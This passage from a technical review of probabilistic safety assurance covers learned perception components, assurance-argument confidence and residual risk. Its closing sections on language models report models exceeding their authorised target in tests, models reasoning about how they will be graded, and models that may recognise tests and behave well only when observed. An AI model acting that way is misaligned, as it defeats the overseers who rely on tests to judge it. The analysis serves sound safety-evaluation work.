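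Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but replies that the binomial formula serves only to set requirements and that engineers must verify the finished system on realistic sequences of images. This defence is sound only if the engineers test the requirement for whole encounters, because the detector in the glare example meets the limit of 0.1 per image and still fails the system target by a factor of 100.

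Testing whole encounters may not take more data than testing individual images. Pai calculates that engineers need 26,393 independent images to estimate the miss rate per image closely enough. Images from the same encounter are not independent, so, read strictly, this means 26,393 encounters. About 15,000 independent encounters without a failure would support the system target directly, at 95% classical confidence, with no assumption about how images within an encounter are related.

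### A monitor's alarm as evidence

A run-time monitor can provide evidence about the input the network is currently handling. SafeML compares incoming data with the training data and raises an alarm when they differ too much. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) uses SafeML in a simulated platoon, a line of automated vehicles that follow a human-driven one and read speed-limit signs.

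When the network labels a sign, the monitor compares the new image with training images of the predicted class. For each of the three colour channels, it measures the distance between the two distributions of pixel values and calculates a *p-value*, the chance of a distance at least that large if the image came from the same distribution as the training images. The monitor raises the alarm if the p-value in any channel is 0.01 or less.

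A *Bayesian network*, a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities, then combines the alarm with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the next vehicle and the quality of its sensors. It outputs a probability for each of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure", in which the vehicle should stop relying on the sign reader. The results below are for safe distances and good sensors.

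| Alarm | Speed, judged by the predicted limit | Fully safe | Critical ML failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Within limit | 42.5% | 4.1% |
| No | Over limit | 10.2% | 4.0% |
| Yes | Within limit | 2.4% | 54.1% |
| Yes | Over limit | 3.0% | 42.5% |

The 54.1% figure follows from the conditional probabilities in the Bayesian network, which Arshadizadeh and colleagues do not derive from observed misreadings, so it can't be taken as the chance that the sign-reading network has misread the sign. The Bayesian network produced the same figure for every alarm with the speed within the limit, including one in which the sign-reading network was correct. It receives only a yes or a no from the monitor, so a barely significant p-value has the same effect as an extreme one.

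The p-value measures how unusual the image is, not the chance that the network will misread it. The network can read an unusual image correctly or misread an ordinary one. A sign with a partly covered digit, for example, might have normal brightness and colours and so cause no alarm.

To use the alarm in a probabilistic claim, an assessor needs to know how often it occurs when the network is right and when it is wrong. Suppose the network misreads 1% of signs, and the monitor raises an alarm for 90% of the misread signs and 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 signs, the monitor would raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, and would miss 10 misread signs. The chance of a misreading would be about 15% after an alarm and 0.1% without one. If the vehicle always reacted safely to an alarm, the remaining failure rate would be one sign in 1,000, and false alarms would interrupt normal operation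 at about one sign in 20.

The platooning study cannot supply these rates. Its table of cases with the monitor lists eight alarms, six for misread signs and two for signs read correctly, but the researchers deliberately concentrated on misread images. They mention occasional missed detections in their conclusion but give no rate. The rates would also have to be measured over whole encounters, because a monitor that misses a problem in one frame may well miss it in the next.

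### Evidence for each situation

*CUBICS* estimates its separate failure probability for each situation from results collected in *shadow mode*, in which the detector's outputs do not control the vehicle. The method expresses the count of successes r and failures s in each situation as three numbers that add up to 1:

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

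This notation comes from *subjective logic*, a system for reasoning with explicit uncertainty. With the default settings, it is equivalent to updating a uniform prior, and the expected success rate is the belief plus half the uncertainty.

In a simulation of 5,000 operating cycles with eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day, the estimates converged on the failure rates the researchers had built in. They then tested a detector on 10,000 images from a public collection of driving scenes. Each person in an image counted as one trial.

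| Situation | People detected | People missed | Expected detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall figure does not show the poor result in fog. With only 22 people in fog, a 95% interval for the failure rate there runs from about 10% to 44%, and it should probably be wider because people in the same photograph are not independent trials. Even so, the result is a good reason for engineers to collect more foggy images or keep the vehicle out of fog. Like any classifier's pfd, these rates do not measure safety, since a distant pedestrian counts the same as one just ahead.

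For an overall claim, CUBICS combines the situations, weighting each by how often it occurs. The expected rate is again 65.3%, but the uncertainty is 21 times higher than in the pooled calculation, equivalent to having about 1,150 observations instead of 24,650. CUBICS treats the narrower pooled result as overconfident. If future driving has the same mix of situations as the images, that criticism is wrong about counting error, because randomly sampling situations and outcomes together already accounts for chance variation in the mix. The wider result leaves a margin for a different mix, but the size of that margin is not based on how much the mix might change.

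The estimates are also sensitive to errors in classifying the situation. If the system misfiled 1% of the clear-day results under fog at dawn or dusk, the expected detection rate in those conditions would rise from 25% to 51%. If it misfiled 10%, the rate would rise to 63% and look almost normal. *CUBICS* says that the stated uncertainty rises as more results are misfiled, but its formula gives a fall from 0.083 to 0.030 when 1% are misfiled. An assessor could therefore get a wrong estimate that appears better supported.

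When the system assigns probabilities to several possible situations, CUBICS splits each result among them in proportion. If fog has a probability of 80% and rain 20%, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 failures to the fog count and 0.2 to the rain count. This helps only if the probabilities are accurate.

### When a confidence score is a failure probability

Many networks attach a confidence score to each answer. *Monte Carlo dropout*, another common way to estimate uncertainty, runs the network several times on the same input with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. Wide variation suggests that the answer is uncertain. Close agreement shows that the answer is stable, but it can still be wrong. For example, a network trained without any examples of overturned lorries might label one as open road on every run.

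*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) combines this measure with other evidence for a self-parking car. Its Bayesian network takes in the weather, the lighting, how well the training data cover the relevant scenes, and the variation between dropout runs. Sensor readings update the network as the car moves, and the network produces a confidence score for the car's object detector. The score therefore responds to fog or darkness even when the detector's outputs stay stable.

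The score is still not a failure probability. Experts set the initial conditional probabilities and can later refine them using simulation or operation. Data coverage is measured as the share of training samples that show relevant scenes, and no general rule converts that share into an error rate. A score of 0.95 would mean a 5% chance of error only if the detector was wrong in about 5% of the cases that received that score.

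Checking whether a model's scores match its actual error rates is called *calibration*, and it needs labelled data from the intended use. The amount of that data limits how strong a claim the score can support. If a detector assigns some images a one-in-a-million chance of error, an assessor would need about three million independent images with that score, and no detector errors on any of them, to support the figure at 95% classical confidence. Without that evidence, the score can still help decide when to slow down or hand over to a simpler backup.

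### What the standards ask for

Standards have only begun to address these questions. The main one for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It covers safety-related systems that use AI in mass-produced vehicles and includes a section on the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments. Its scope includes the aim of supporting a claim of "the absence of unreasonable risk" but gives no failure probability that a learned component must meet. A developer therefore has to derive any such number from the vehicle's safety target, as Pai does for the aircraft.

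UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, takes a similar approach. It requires a structured safety case and indicators that show whether the case still holds in operation, but leaves the developer to justify the acceptable level of risk. The older road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 recognises "proven in use" arguments, though *CUBICS* notes that the standard does not explain how to build one for a learned component whose performance depends on its surroundings.

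Current aviation guidance sets numerical targets for hardware but not for software. Pai expects regulators to require numerical targets for learned components too, in addition to the existing checks on the development process. EASA has already proposed linking the safety objectives of an aircraft system to the performance measures of its learned components, but its guidance does not explain how to derive one from the other.

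## Confidence in a whole safety argument, and the chance that the argument is wrong

Anyone who derives a numerical target for a learned component, or puts a failure probability into an assurance case, has to persuade a regulator that the derivation is sound. For example, 4,603 simulated demands with no observed failure support a pfd below one in a thousand for a reactor's protection software only if those demands resembled real ones and the testers would have noticed a failure. An assessor may doubt either condition, and the formula for the test does not account for that doubt.

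The claim "the pfd is below one in a thousand" contains a probability that describes how the software behaves. An assessor who is 95% sure of that claim adds a second probability, which describes their belief that it is true. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call the two kinds of assessment internal and external. Assessors can move some of their doubt inside the claim, as conservative Bayesian inference does when it yields "at least 95% confidence that the pfd is below 0.001". But that claim also rests on assumptions that an assessor can doubt.

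### A claim and the conditions it depends on

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and judging assurance cases. It links a main claim to the subclaims that support it, and those to evidence. For the reactor software, a small part of the case might look like this:

- *Claim:* the pfd is below one in a thousand.
- *Subclaim 1:* the software handled 4,603 simulated demands without a failure.
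- *Subclaim 2:* the simulated demands were a fair sample of real ones.
- *Subclaim 3:* the checking procedure would have detected any failure.
- *Side condition:* the demands were independent, so the formula for the test applies.

Bloomfield and Rushby call the side condition a *sideclaim*. Logically it is one more premise, but they list it separately because the conditions for using a method are often the main source of remaining doubt.

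A *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt some part of the case. Here, a reviewer might object that the testers worked out the expected answers from the same requirements document the programmers used, so a mistake in it would affect both the program and the tests. The developers could respond by having an independent team work out the expected answers. If they cannot remove a doubt, they have to show that the remaining risk is negligible, or at least small and under control. For example, ten unresolved minor warnings from a code-checking tool might be acceptable where a hundred would not be.

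In 2011, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed giving the reasons for confidence in a safety argument in a separate, linked argument.

### Products and sums of doubts

Suppose the assessor is 99%, 95% and 97% confident in the three subclaims, and 98% confident in the side condition. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all four hold is the product, 89.4%. If they do, the uniform prior gives 99% Bayesian confidence in the bound on the pfd. The chance that all four hold and the pfd is within the bound is therefore 88.5%.

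Without assuming independence, the assessor can add the doubts, which total 1 + 5 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 12 percentage points, so confidence is at least 88%. Both results are lower limits on confidence in the claim, because the pfd could be below one in a thousand even if the argument for it failed.

The two methods nearly agree here because the doubts are few and small. In a full assurance case they give much lower figures. With twenty subclaims at 95% each,

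product: 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

sum of doubts: 1 − 20 × 0.05 = 0.

If the same mistake would defeat all twenty subclaims, the chance that they are all true is still 95%. So an assessor who knows only the individual figures can conclude only that this chance is between zero and 95%. To guarantee 95% without assuming independence, each subclaim would need a 99.75% chance of being true. Bloomfield and Rushby recommended both calculations in earlier work, but no longer recommend them for general use. They found that the result for the top claim was always very low and hardly depended on the structure of the argument.

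### Networks and theories of evidence

A Bayesian network can represent doubts that depend on one another. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which software has passed its tests and an assessor wants to know whether it is correct. Developers write both the software and the test oracle from one specification, so a mistake in the specification can make both wrong. The assessor starts with 99% confidence in the specification. Incorrect software has a 5% chance of passing the tests if the oracle is correct and a 30% chance if the oracle is wrong.

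Bloomfield and Rushby report that incorrect software would pass 33% of the time overall, but an average of 5% and 30% cannot exceed 30%. Their results fit a chance of 85.7% instead of the stated 30%. A program would produce 85.7% if someone entered 30 and 5 as weights for passing and failing and the program rescaled them to add up to 100%. With the stated 30%, incorrect software passes about 14% of the time, and confidence in software that has passed is 99.8% rather than the reported 99.5%.

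The general lesson of the example still holds after the correction. If the assessor also requires a specification that is easy to test against, the oracle is more likely to be correct, and the chance that incorrect software passes falls by nearly half. Bloomfield and Rushby say that they made up the input figures and that the relationships matter more than the values. But an assessor who uses a network to reach a decision also needs the values, including a conditional probability for every combination of causes.

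*Dempster-Shafer theory* lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. A camera system might assign 60% to a traffic light being red, 30% to "red or yellow" and 10% to any colour. The *belief* in red is then 60%, and its *plausibility* is 100% because all three assignments allow for red. Subjective logic, which *CUBICS* uses for its detection rates, has a similar purpose.

The original rule for combining independent sources can give implausible results. It multiplies the sources' weights, discards the combinations that conflict, and rescales the rest. Suppose one camera gives 99% to red and 1% to yellow, and another gives 99% to green and 1% to yellow. Yellow is the only colour both cameras allow, so the rule gives it 100%. Researchers have proposed many other rules, and Bloomfield and Rushby take this variety as a sign that nobody has settled how to apply the theory.

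### How a good average can hide an uncontrolled hazard

The most thorough criticism of these methods comes from two NASA researchers. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016; shorter journal version 2017) examined twelve methods, of which five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related approaches, and one used weighted averages. For nine of the twelve, they found an example with an implausible result. The table shows examples from three.

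| Type of method | Change to the example | Result before | Result after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster-Shafer | Evidence for one of 21 hazards becomes very poor | 0.801 | 0.765 |
| Dempster-Shafer | Analysts then list 19 of the other hazards as one | 0.765 | 0.079 |
| Weighted average, from −2 to 2 | Engineer thinks that one of ten hazards is probably not under control | 2.00 | 1.85 |
| Weighted average, from −2 to 2 | Analysts then list the other nine hazards as one | 1.85 | 1.25 |
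| Bayesian network | Confidence that the hazard list is complete falls from 99.9% to 0.1% | 89.996% | 86.404% |

In the first and third rows, good evidence about most hazards hides bad evidence about one. In the second and fourth, analysts count the hazards differently, but the system and the evidence stay the same.

The last row is the most striking. An assessor who is almost certain that the list of hazards is incomplete should have little confidence in an argument that covers only the hazards on the list. The published results fit the formula

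confidence in safety = 90% × (1 − 0.04 × doubt about the list),

so even complete distrust of the list could not bring confidence below 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby give the lower input as 0.01%, but Graydon and Holloway used 0.1%, and only that value produces 86.404%.

Another method scores a hazard log on whether a different person checked it, whether a manager can confirm this, and whether there are records of the staff's training and competence. Two engineers with a long record of incompetence could earn the top score, because the method checks that records exist but not what they show. A network from a European project has separate entries for how often a system fails and how severe its failures are. It gives the same result whether a system's worst failures are its rarest or its most frequent, although the risk is about a million times as great in the second case.

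Graydon and Holloway accept that counterexamples do not show that a method usually fails, and say they are not disputing the underlying probability theory. Their main complaint is that the people proposing the methods had little evidence that the methods work. One team had compared its method with the judgements of 31 master's students. The method differed from a student's judgement by about as much as students' own judgements varied when they repeated the task, but the team had set up and tested the method on the same data. Another team surveyed 21 safety experts, and 13 agreed that its method would make assessments more accurate, but the survey measured the experts' opinions rather than the method's accuracy.

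They also expected defenders to call the inputs in the counterexamples unrealistic, so they kept the weights and rules from the original papers wherever they could. They suggested three tests for any new method. Different assessors should get similar results from the same argument, different acceptable arguments for the same system should give similar results, and systems assigned higher confidence should have fewer accidents.

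### Soundness first, then numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the methods in the survey rely too much on a single number. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers first look for defeaters and resolve them. They then check that the subclaims are true and that the main claim follows from them. They calculate confidence only if the argument passes, and use it to find weak places and decide where more evidence is worth gathering.

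The calculation treats each subclaim as removing some of the reasons for doubting the main claim. The right formula depends on whether the subclaims remove different doubts or the same ones. For three subclaims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%, the formulas give the following results.

| Relation between the subclaims | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| All necessary, dependence unknown | Sum of doubts | 55% |
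| All necessary and independent | Product | 61% |
| Each builds on the previous one | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76% |
| They cover separate shares of 50%, 30% and 20% | Weighted average | 86.5% |
| One covers everything that the others cover | Highest value | 90% |
| Each supports the whole claim independently | 1 − product of doubts | 99.7% |

The third row uses conditional probabilities. If the first subclaim is true, the second has a probability of 89%, and if both are true, the third has a probability of 95%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives an example of this form, the claim that developers will take a dangerous AI function offline within a week. To do so, they must detect an attack, update the safety case and remove the system in time. These steps have probabilities of 48%, 81% and 56%, each conditional on the steps before it, so confidence in the claim is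 22%.

The last row applies when two kinds of evidence support the same claim. Suppose developers need to show that a program contains no unreachable code, such as old debugging routines that a fault might activate. Testing gives them 95% confidence, and a tool that analyses the code without running it gives them 90%. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%.

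Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply by confidence in the side condition that the two kinds of evidence are adequate and independent. If that confidence is 90%, the result is 89.5%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so adding favourable evidence has reduced confidence. The multiplication assigns zero confidence if the side condition fails, but the test evidence would still stand if the two kinds of evidence were not independent. Using 95% in that case gives 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%.

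The same multiplication works much better for the hazard list. If we have 90% confidence in the control of the listed hazards and 85% confidence in the list, the result is 76.5%. Raising confidence in the list to 99.9% gives 89.9%. With almost no confidence in the list, the result is close to zero, and reviewers would have rejected the argument as unsound anyway.

### What the soundness check has to catch

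The reply answers the extreme counterexamples. Reviewers who know that the evidence for one of 21 hazards is very poor will not accept that this hazard is under control, so an average cannot hide the poor evidence. They would also notice that two engineers were incompetent if they checked the contents of the records.

The average confidence across a set of safety claims can depend on how the hazards are counted. With equal weights, one claim at 95% confidence and one at 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten claims at 95% raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this problem contrived, because ten small test campaigns would each give less confidence than one large one. That is true of testing, but in Graydon and Holloway's examples only the labels change. Bloomfield and Rushby's weighted formula answers the problem better. If the weights represent shares of risk,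 the ten smaller claims have the same total weight as the original one, and the average stays at 72.5%.

Intermediate cases are harder. Suppose 20 hazards carry equal risk, and an assessor is 99% sure that the system controls each of 19 of them and 70% sure about the twentieth. The weighted average is 97.6%, but confidence that the system controls every hazard cannot exceed 70%. Whether the soundness check prevents an assessor from using the average for that claim depends on whether reviewers treat a 70% claim as true, and Bloomfield and Rushby set no numerical threshold. They note, however, that the calculation gives a figure for every subclaim, so an assessor who looks below the top of the argument will find the 70%.

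The weighted average can also overstate the probability that a system can handle every kind of dangerous event. In one of their examples, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone and 10% from all other cases, with confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% respectively. If those shares show how often each kind arises, the average of 90.5% is a reasonable probability that the system will handle the next dangerous event. But a system in long service will meet all three kinds, and the probability that it can handle them all is at most 80%.

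The reply removes some bad formulas but shifts much of the difficulty to people, who must judge whether the argument is sound and how its subclaims are related. The second judgement can change the result from 55% to 99.7% with the same three inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby report no trial in which different teams judged the same case, and the evidence that Graydon and Holloway asked for is still missing.

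That is a reason not to use the final figure as a pass mark, though the calculation can still help reviewers see which doubts matter most. Vague words are no safer than figures. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. They also mention that before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost, managers relied on precise risk figures while engineers had serious doubts about the seals in cold weather.

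### The risk that remains if the argument is wrong

Doubt about an argument matters most when the argument supports a very small probability. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for the total risk, which they take from the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Dependability Assessment of Software for Safety Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2018):

total risk = P(argument right) × risk if right + P(argument wrong) × risk if wrong.

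Suppose an argument supports a catastrophic failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. An assessor is 99% confident in the argument and thinks that the rate would be 10⁻⁴ if it were wrong. Then

total risk = 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

This is about a thousand times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If engineers improved the design until the argument supported a rate of zero, the total would fall by only about 0.1%. The chance of an error in the argument therefore limits how low a risk anyone can reasonably claim. To reduce the second term to 10⁻⁹ while the risk if the argument is wrong stays the same, the assessor would need 99.999% confidence in the argument.

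Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, reached a similar conclusion for a claim about a probability of failure on demand (pfd). They used the worst case that later became the starting point for conservative Bayesian inference, in which doubt x about a bound y gives a pfd of x + y − xy. To support a requirement of 10⁻⁵, both the claimed pfd and the doubt must be smaller than 10⁻⁵. Bloomfield and colleagues think a real expert would be unlikely to state such high confidence, or to be believed if they did.

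Doubt raises the expected pfd even when the expert does not assume the worst. Bloomfield and colleagues use a skewed distribution to describe an expert's beliefs about a pfd, with a most likely value of 0.003, in the middle of the SIL 2 band. If the expert is less than about 67% confident that the system belongs in that band or a better one, the mean is above 0.01, in the weaker SIL 1 band.

They also asked 12 experts to judge a safety function after a presentation, further information and a group discussion. Three gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that it met SIL 2, but their beliefs implied a mean pfd of 0.01, which is on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 1. Twelve judgements of one system are too few to show how experts behave in general, but the result is consistent with a skewed distribution.

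This explains why safety assessors often claim one level less than the evidence seems to support. UK regulation already expects operators to make risks as low as reasonably practicable. In an earlier study of computers in the nuclear industry, two of the three authors helped to propose a companion principle, that assessors should be as *confident* as reasonably practicable. Under that principle, extra testing can be worthwhile even if it leads to no change in the system.

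### How often careful arguments fail

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applied the same reasoning to catastrophes that could kill billions of people. If a report gives the probability of a catastrophe as one in a billion, that figure is conditional on the report's argument being sound. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is one in a thousand. The overall probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million.

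To estimate how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues gathered error rates from several fields. A study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract 0.1–1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospitals get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. These fields are unlike safety engineering, and many of the errors would not reverse a conclusion. But the rates make it hard to believe that a long safety argument has less than a one in a million chance of a serious mistake.

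Ord and colleagues separate errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody then knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. In an assurance case, an incomplete hazard list is an error of model, and the impossible 33% in the software-testing example is an error of calculation.

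Their main case concerns particle accelerators. Before one opened at Brookhaven in the United States, physicists examined whether it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth, and put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong.

The argument turned out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived natural collisions of the same kind. Five years after the accelerator started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below 10⁻¹² per year, lower than the original. The case shows that experts can miss a serious flaw and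 that a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

One of the physicists who analysed the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator at CERN near Geneva, spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The total risk could not be put that low, because no one could be that confident that the argument was sound. Ord and colleagues calculated that, with 6.5 billion people at risk, an acceptable limit of 1,000 expected deaths and a one in 10,000 chance that the argument was flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low.

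Ord and colleagues answer several objections to this reasoning. One is that uncertainty could make the true risk lower as well as higher. They reply that an estimate of one in a billion leaves far more room above it than below. Another is that the argument may seem to forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless. They reply that there is no more reason to fear dropping a pencil than not dropping it. A further objection is that their own argument could be wrong. Even if the chance of that were 90%, the remaining 10% chance that it is right would raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

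Ord and colleagues admit that the risk if the argument is wrong is usually the hardest figure to estimate, and the total depends directly on it. In the engineering example, reducing this risk from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁷ per hour would reduce the total from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁹. For an unprecedented physics experiment, assessors have little on which to base an estimate. For software, they can look at how often similar systems have failed, including those whose safety arguments later proved wrong.

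### Independent arguments and limits on the error

A second argument can lower the floor if it does not share the first one's mistakes. Safety engineers call the combination a *multi-legged* argument. One leg might rely on testing and the other on a proof that the program meets its specification. Littlewood and Wright, in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, compare it to a system with two different channels, which should be more reliable than either channel alone. UK defence and air-traffic rules had encouraged second legs, but Bloomfield and colleagues found no guidance on how much confidence a second leg adds.

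Suppose each of two arguments supports a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour and has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the rate would be 10⁻⁴ if both were wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is one in 10,000, and the total risk falls from about 10⁻⁶ per hour with one argument to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ with two. If there is also a one in 1,000 chance that both rely on the same mistaken requirement, the total is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. The second argument still reduces the risk by a factor of nine, but the possible shared mistake accounts for about 90% of the remaining risk.

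Testing and proof can easily share a mistake, because both usually judge the program against the same specification. Littlewood and Wright therefore used a Bayesian network to represent the dependence between these two legs of the argument. Separate teams can help if they start from different sources, for example if one works from the written requirements and the other from records of past accidents.

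The later safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments, each meant to hold if the previous one failed. The first was that any tiny black hole would evaporate at once. If that were wrong, a black hole would still have to be both stable and electrically neutral to be dangerous, which was unlikely. Even if such black holes could exist, observations of dense stars showed that they must grow too slowly to matter, because natural collisions would otherwise have produced black holes that destroyed those stars. Ord and colleagues consider the combination much stronger than any of its parts, though an error in the physics they share could still affect all three arguments.

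The other way to lower the floor is to limit how bad things could be if the argument is wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues mention an expert who is sure of not being wrong by more than a factor of 100. The worst-case pfd then becomes

(1 − x)y + x × 100y = y(1 + 99x).

To support a requirement of 10⁻³ with a claimed pfd of 10⁻⁴, the expert now needs about 91% confidence, compared with 99.91% without the limit. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that such a limit is harder to defend than the assumption that failure is certain. Testing could help justify the limit, since 459 demands without failure give 99% classical confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻². But those tests must be sound even if the main argument is not, so they should not depend on the same oracle or assumed conditions of use.

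Engineers can also build the limit into the system. If a separate mechanical backup prevented 999 out of 1,000 of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur if the argument were wrong, the risk if wrong in the earlier example would fall from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁷ per hour. With 99% confidence in the main argument, the total risk would then be about 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The backup's figure needs its own argument, but a failure rate of one in 1,000 is modest enough to check by testing.

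## Probabilistic claims about general-purpose AI models

Engineers can build a mechanical backup for a reactor because they know which event it has to prevent. There is no short list of such events for a large language model, because the same model answers medical questions, writes software and, as an *agent*, carries out long computer tasks by itself. Developers therefore rely heavily on testing it with sample requests, or *prompts*.

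Suppose a developer draws 10,000 prompts at random from a model's ordinary use and gets no dangerous answer. By the 3/p rule, this supports a bound of 3 in 10,000 on the probability of a dangerous answer, at 95% classical confidence. If the model then handles a billion prompts a day, the bound allows up to 300,000 dangerous answers a day. More testing would lower the bound, but the calculation also depends on five conditions that are hard to meet with language models: a clear definition of failure, a stable pattern of use, tests that resemble that use, independent trials and an unchanged model.

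### What counts as a failure

A car crash is usually obvious, but it takes judgement to decide whether a model's answer would help somebody make a weapon. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used three substitutes for that judgement. They calculated the probability that a model produces one particular harmful sentence, the probability that it supplies that sentence's key word when given the words before it, and the share of its answers that contain the key word. The first takes little computation but misses answers that give the same instructions in other words. The third comes closest to measuring how often the model gives harmful answers, but requires generating many complete answers to every prompt.

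A second model can also act as the judge. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) suggest defining "writes buggy code" as writing code in which another model reports a bug. This definition is precise, but the resulting probability is that of the judge reporting a bug, whether or not there is one. If one answer in 100,000 is dangerous and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, about 100 of every 101 flagged answers are false alarms. People can find these by rechecking the flagged answers, but that won't reveal dangerous answers the judge missed.

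A failure probability also depends on what counts as a trial. If an agent goes wrong on one step in 10,000 and the steps are independent, it goes wrong at least once in about 5% of tasks with 500 steps.

### Users and attackers who adapt

People find new uses for a model as they learn what it can do, so its operational profile changes even if the model does not. Suppose one style of prompt gets a dangerous answer half the time but makes up only one prompt in 100 million. It adds 5 × 10⁻⁹ to the failure probability. If somebody publishes this style of prompt and its share grows to one prompt in 10,000, it adds 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 10,000 times as much.

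Attackers respond to a model's defences, unlike bad weather, which does not depend on a car's safety record. When a developer blocks one kind of attack, attackers try others, so a low failure rate on last year's attacks is weak evidence about this year's. An attacker also needs only one success. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is 63%.

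For determined misuse, it therefore makes more sense to treat each attacker as one trial. If 29 independent teams, drawn at random from attackers with a certain skill and budget, all failed, testers would have 95% classical confidence that at most one such team in ten would succeed. However, recruiting a representative sample of criminals or foreign intelligence services is impractical, and the result would apply only until attackers learned something new.

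### Tests that differ from real use

Even without attackers, developers have to choose which conditions to test. According to *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, OpenAI runs its safety tests at the models' lowest reasoning settings because these cover the vast majority of use. That is a sensible way to estimate the average, but it can miss risk in the remaining uses. If 5% of uses involved long reasoning and one in 1,000 of those failed, while one in 100,000 of the others failed, the overall failure rate would be about six times the rate in the tests.

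*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it was authorised to work on. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. These are test frequencies, and the failure rate that the 0% result can rule out depends on the number of runs. With 100 independent runs, the 95% upper bound would be about 3%, and with 1,000 it would be about 0.3%. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it.

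*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions a similar result. OpenAI had hidden a forbidden shortcut in some very hard hacking problems, and Astra never tried to use it. But in at least half of the runs, Astra discussed how it would be graded in its written reasoning. OpenAI calls this *metagaming* and considers it harmless in itself but a precondition for getting around safeguards. It also warns that metagaming may not remain visible in a model's written reasoning. In a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI accepts that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

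The size of the problem depends on how many tests the model recognises. Suppose it recognises a share s of them and never fails on those, but fails with probability f whenever it takes a task to be real. Its chance of passing n tests is [1 − (1 − s)f]ⁿ, so a clean record supports only

f ≤ 3 / [(1 − s)n].

With 1,000 tests, the upper bound on the probability of failure is 0.3% if the model recognises none of them as tests, 0.6% if it recognises half, and about 30% if it recognises 99%. If it recognises them all, there is no bound. Testers cannot determine the share of tests recognised from the model's written reasoning, because the model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

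More tests of the same kind cannot remove this doubt. Suppose an assessor assigns a 60% probability to the model being safe, 35% to its failing once in 100 tasks of any kind, and 5% to its failing once in 100 real tasks but never in a test. After 1,000 clean tests, the 35% has fallen almost to zero and confidence in safety has risen to 92%. Even a million clean tests would not raise it further, because a safe model and one that behaves well only in tests both pass every time. Salako and Zhao's perfectly correlated system had the same effect. Observing real tasks could distinguish the two models, if somebody noticed the failures.

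### Many outputs from one model

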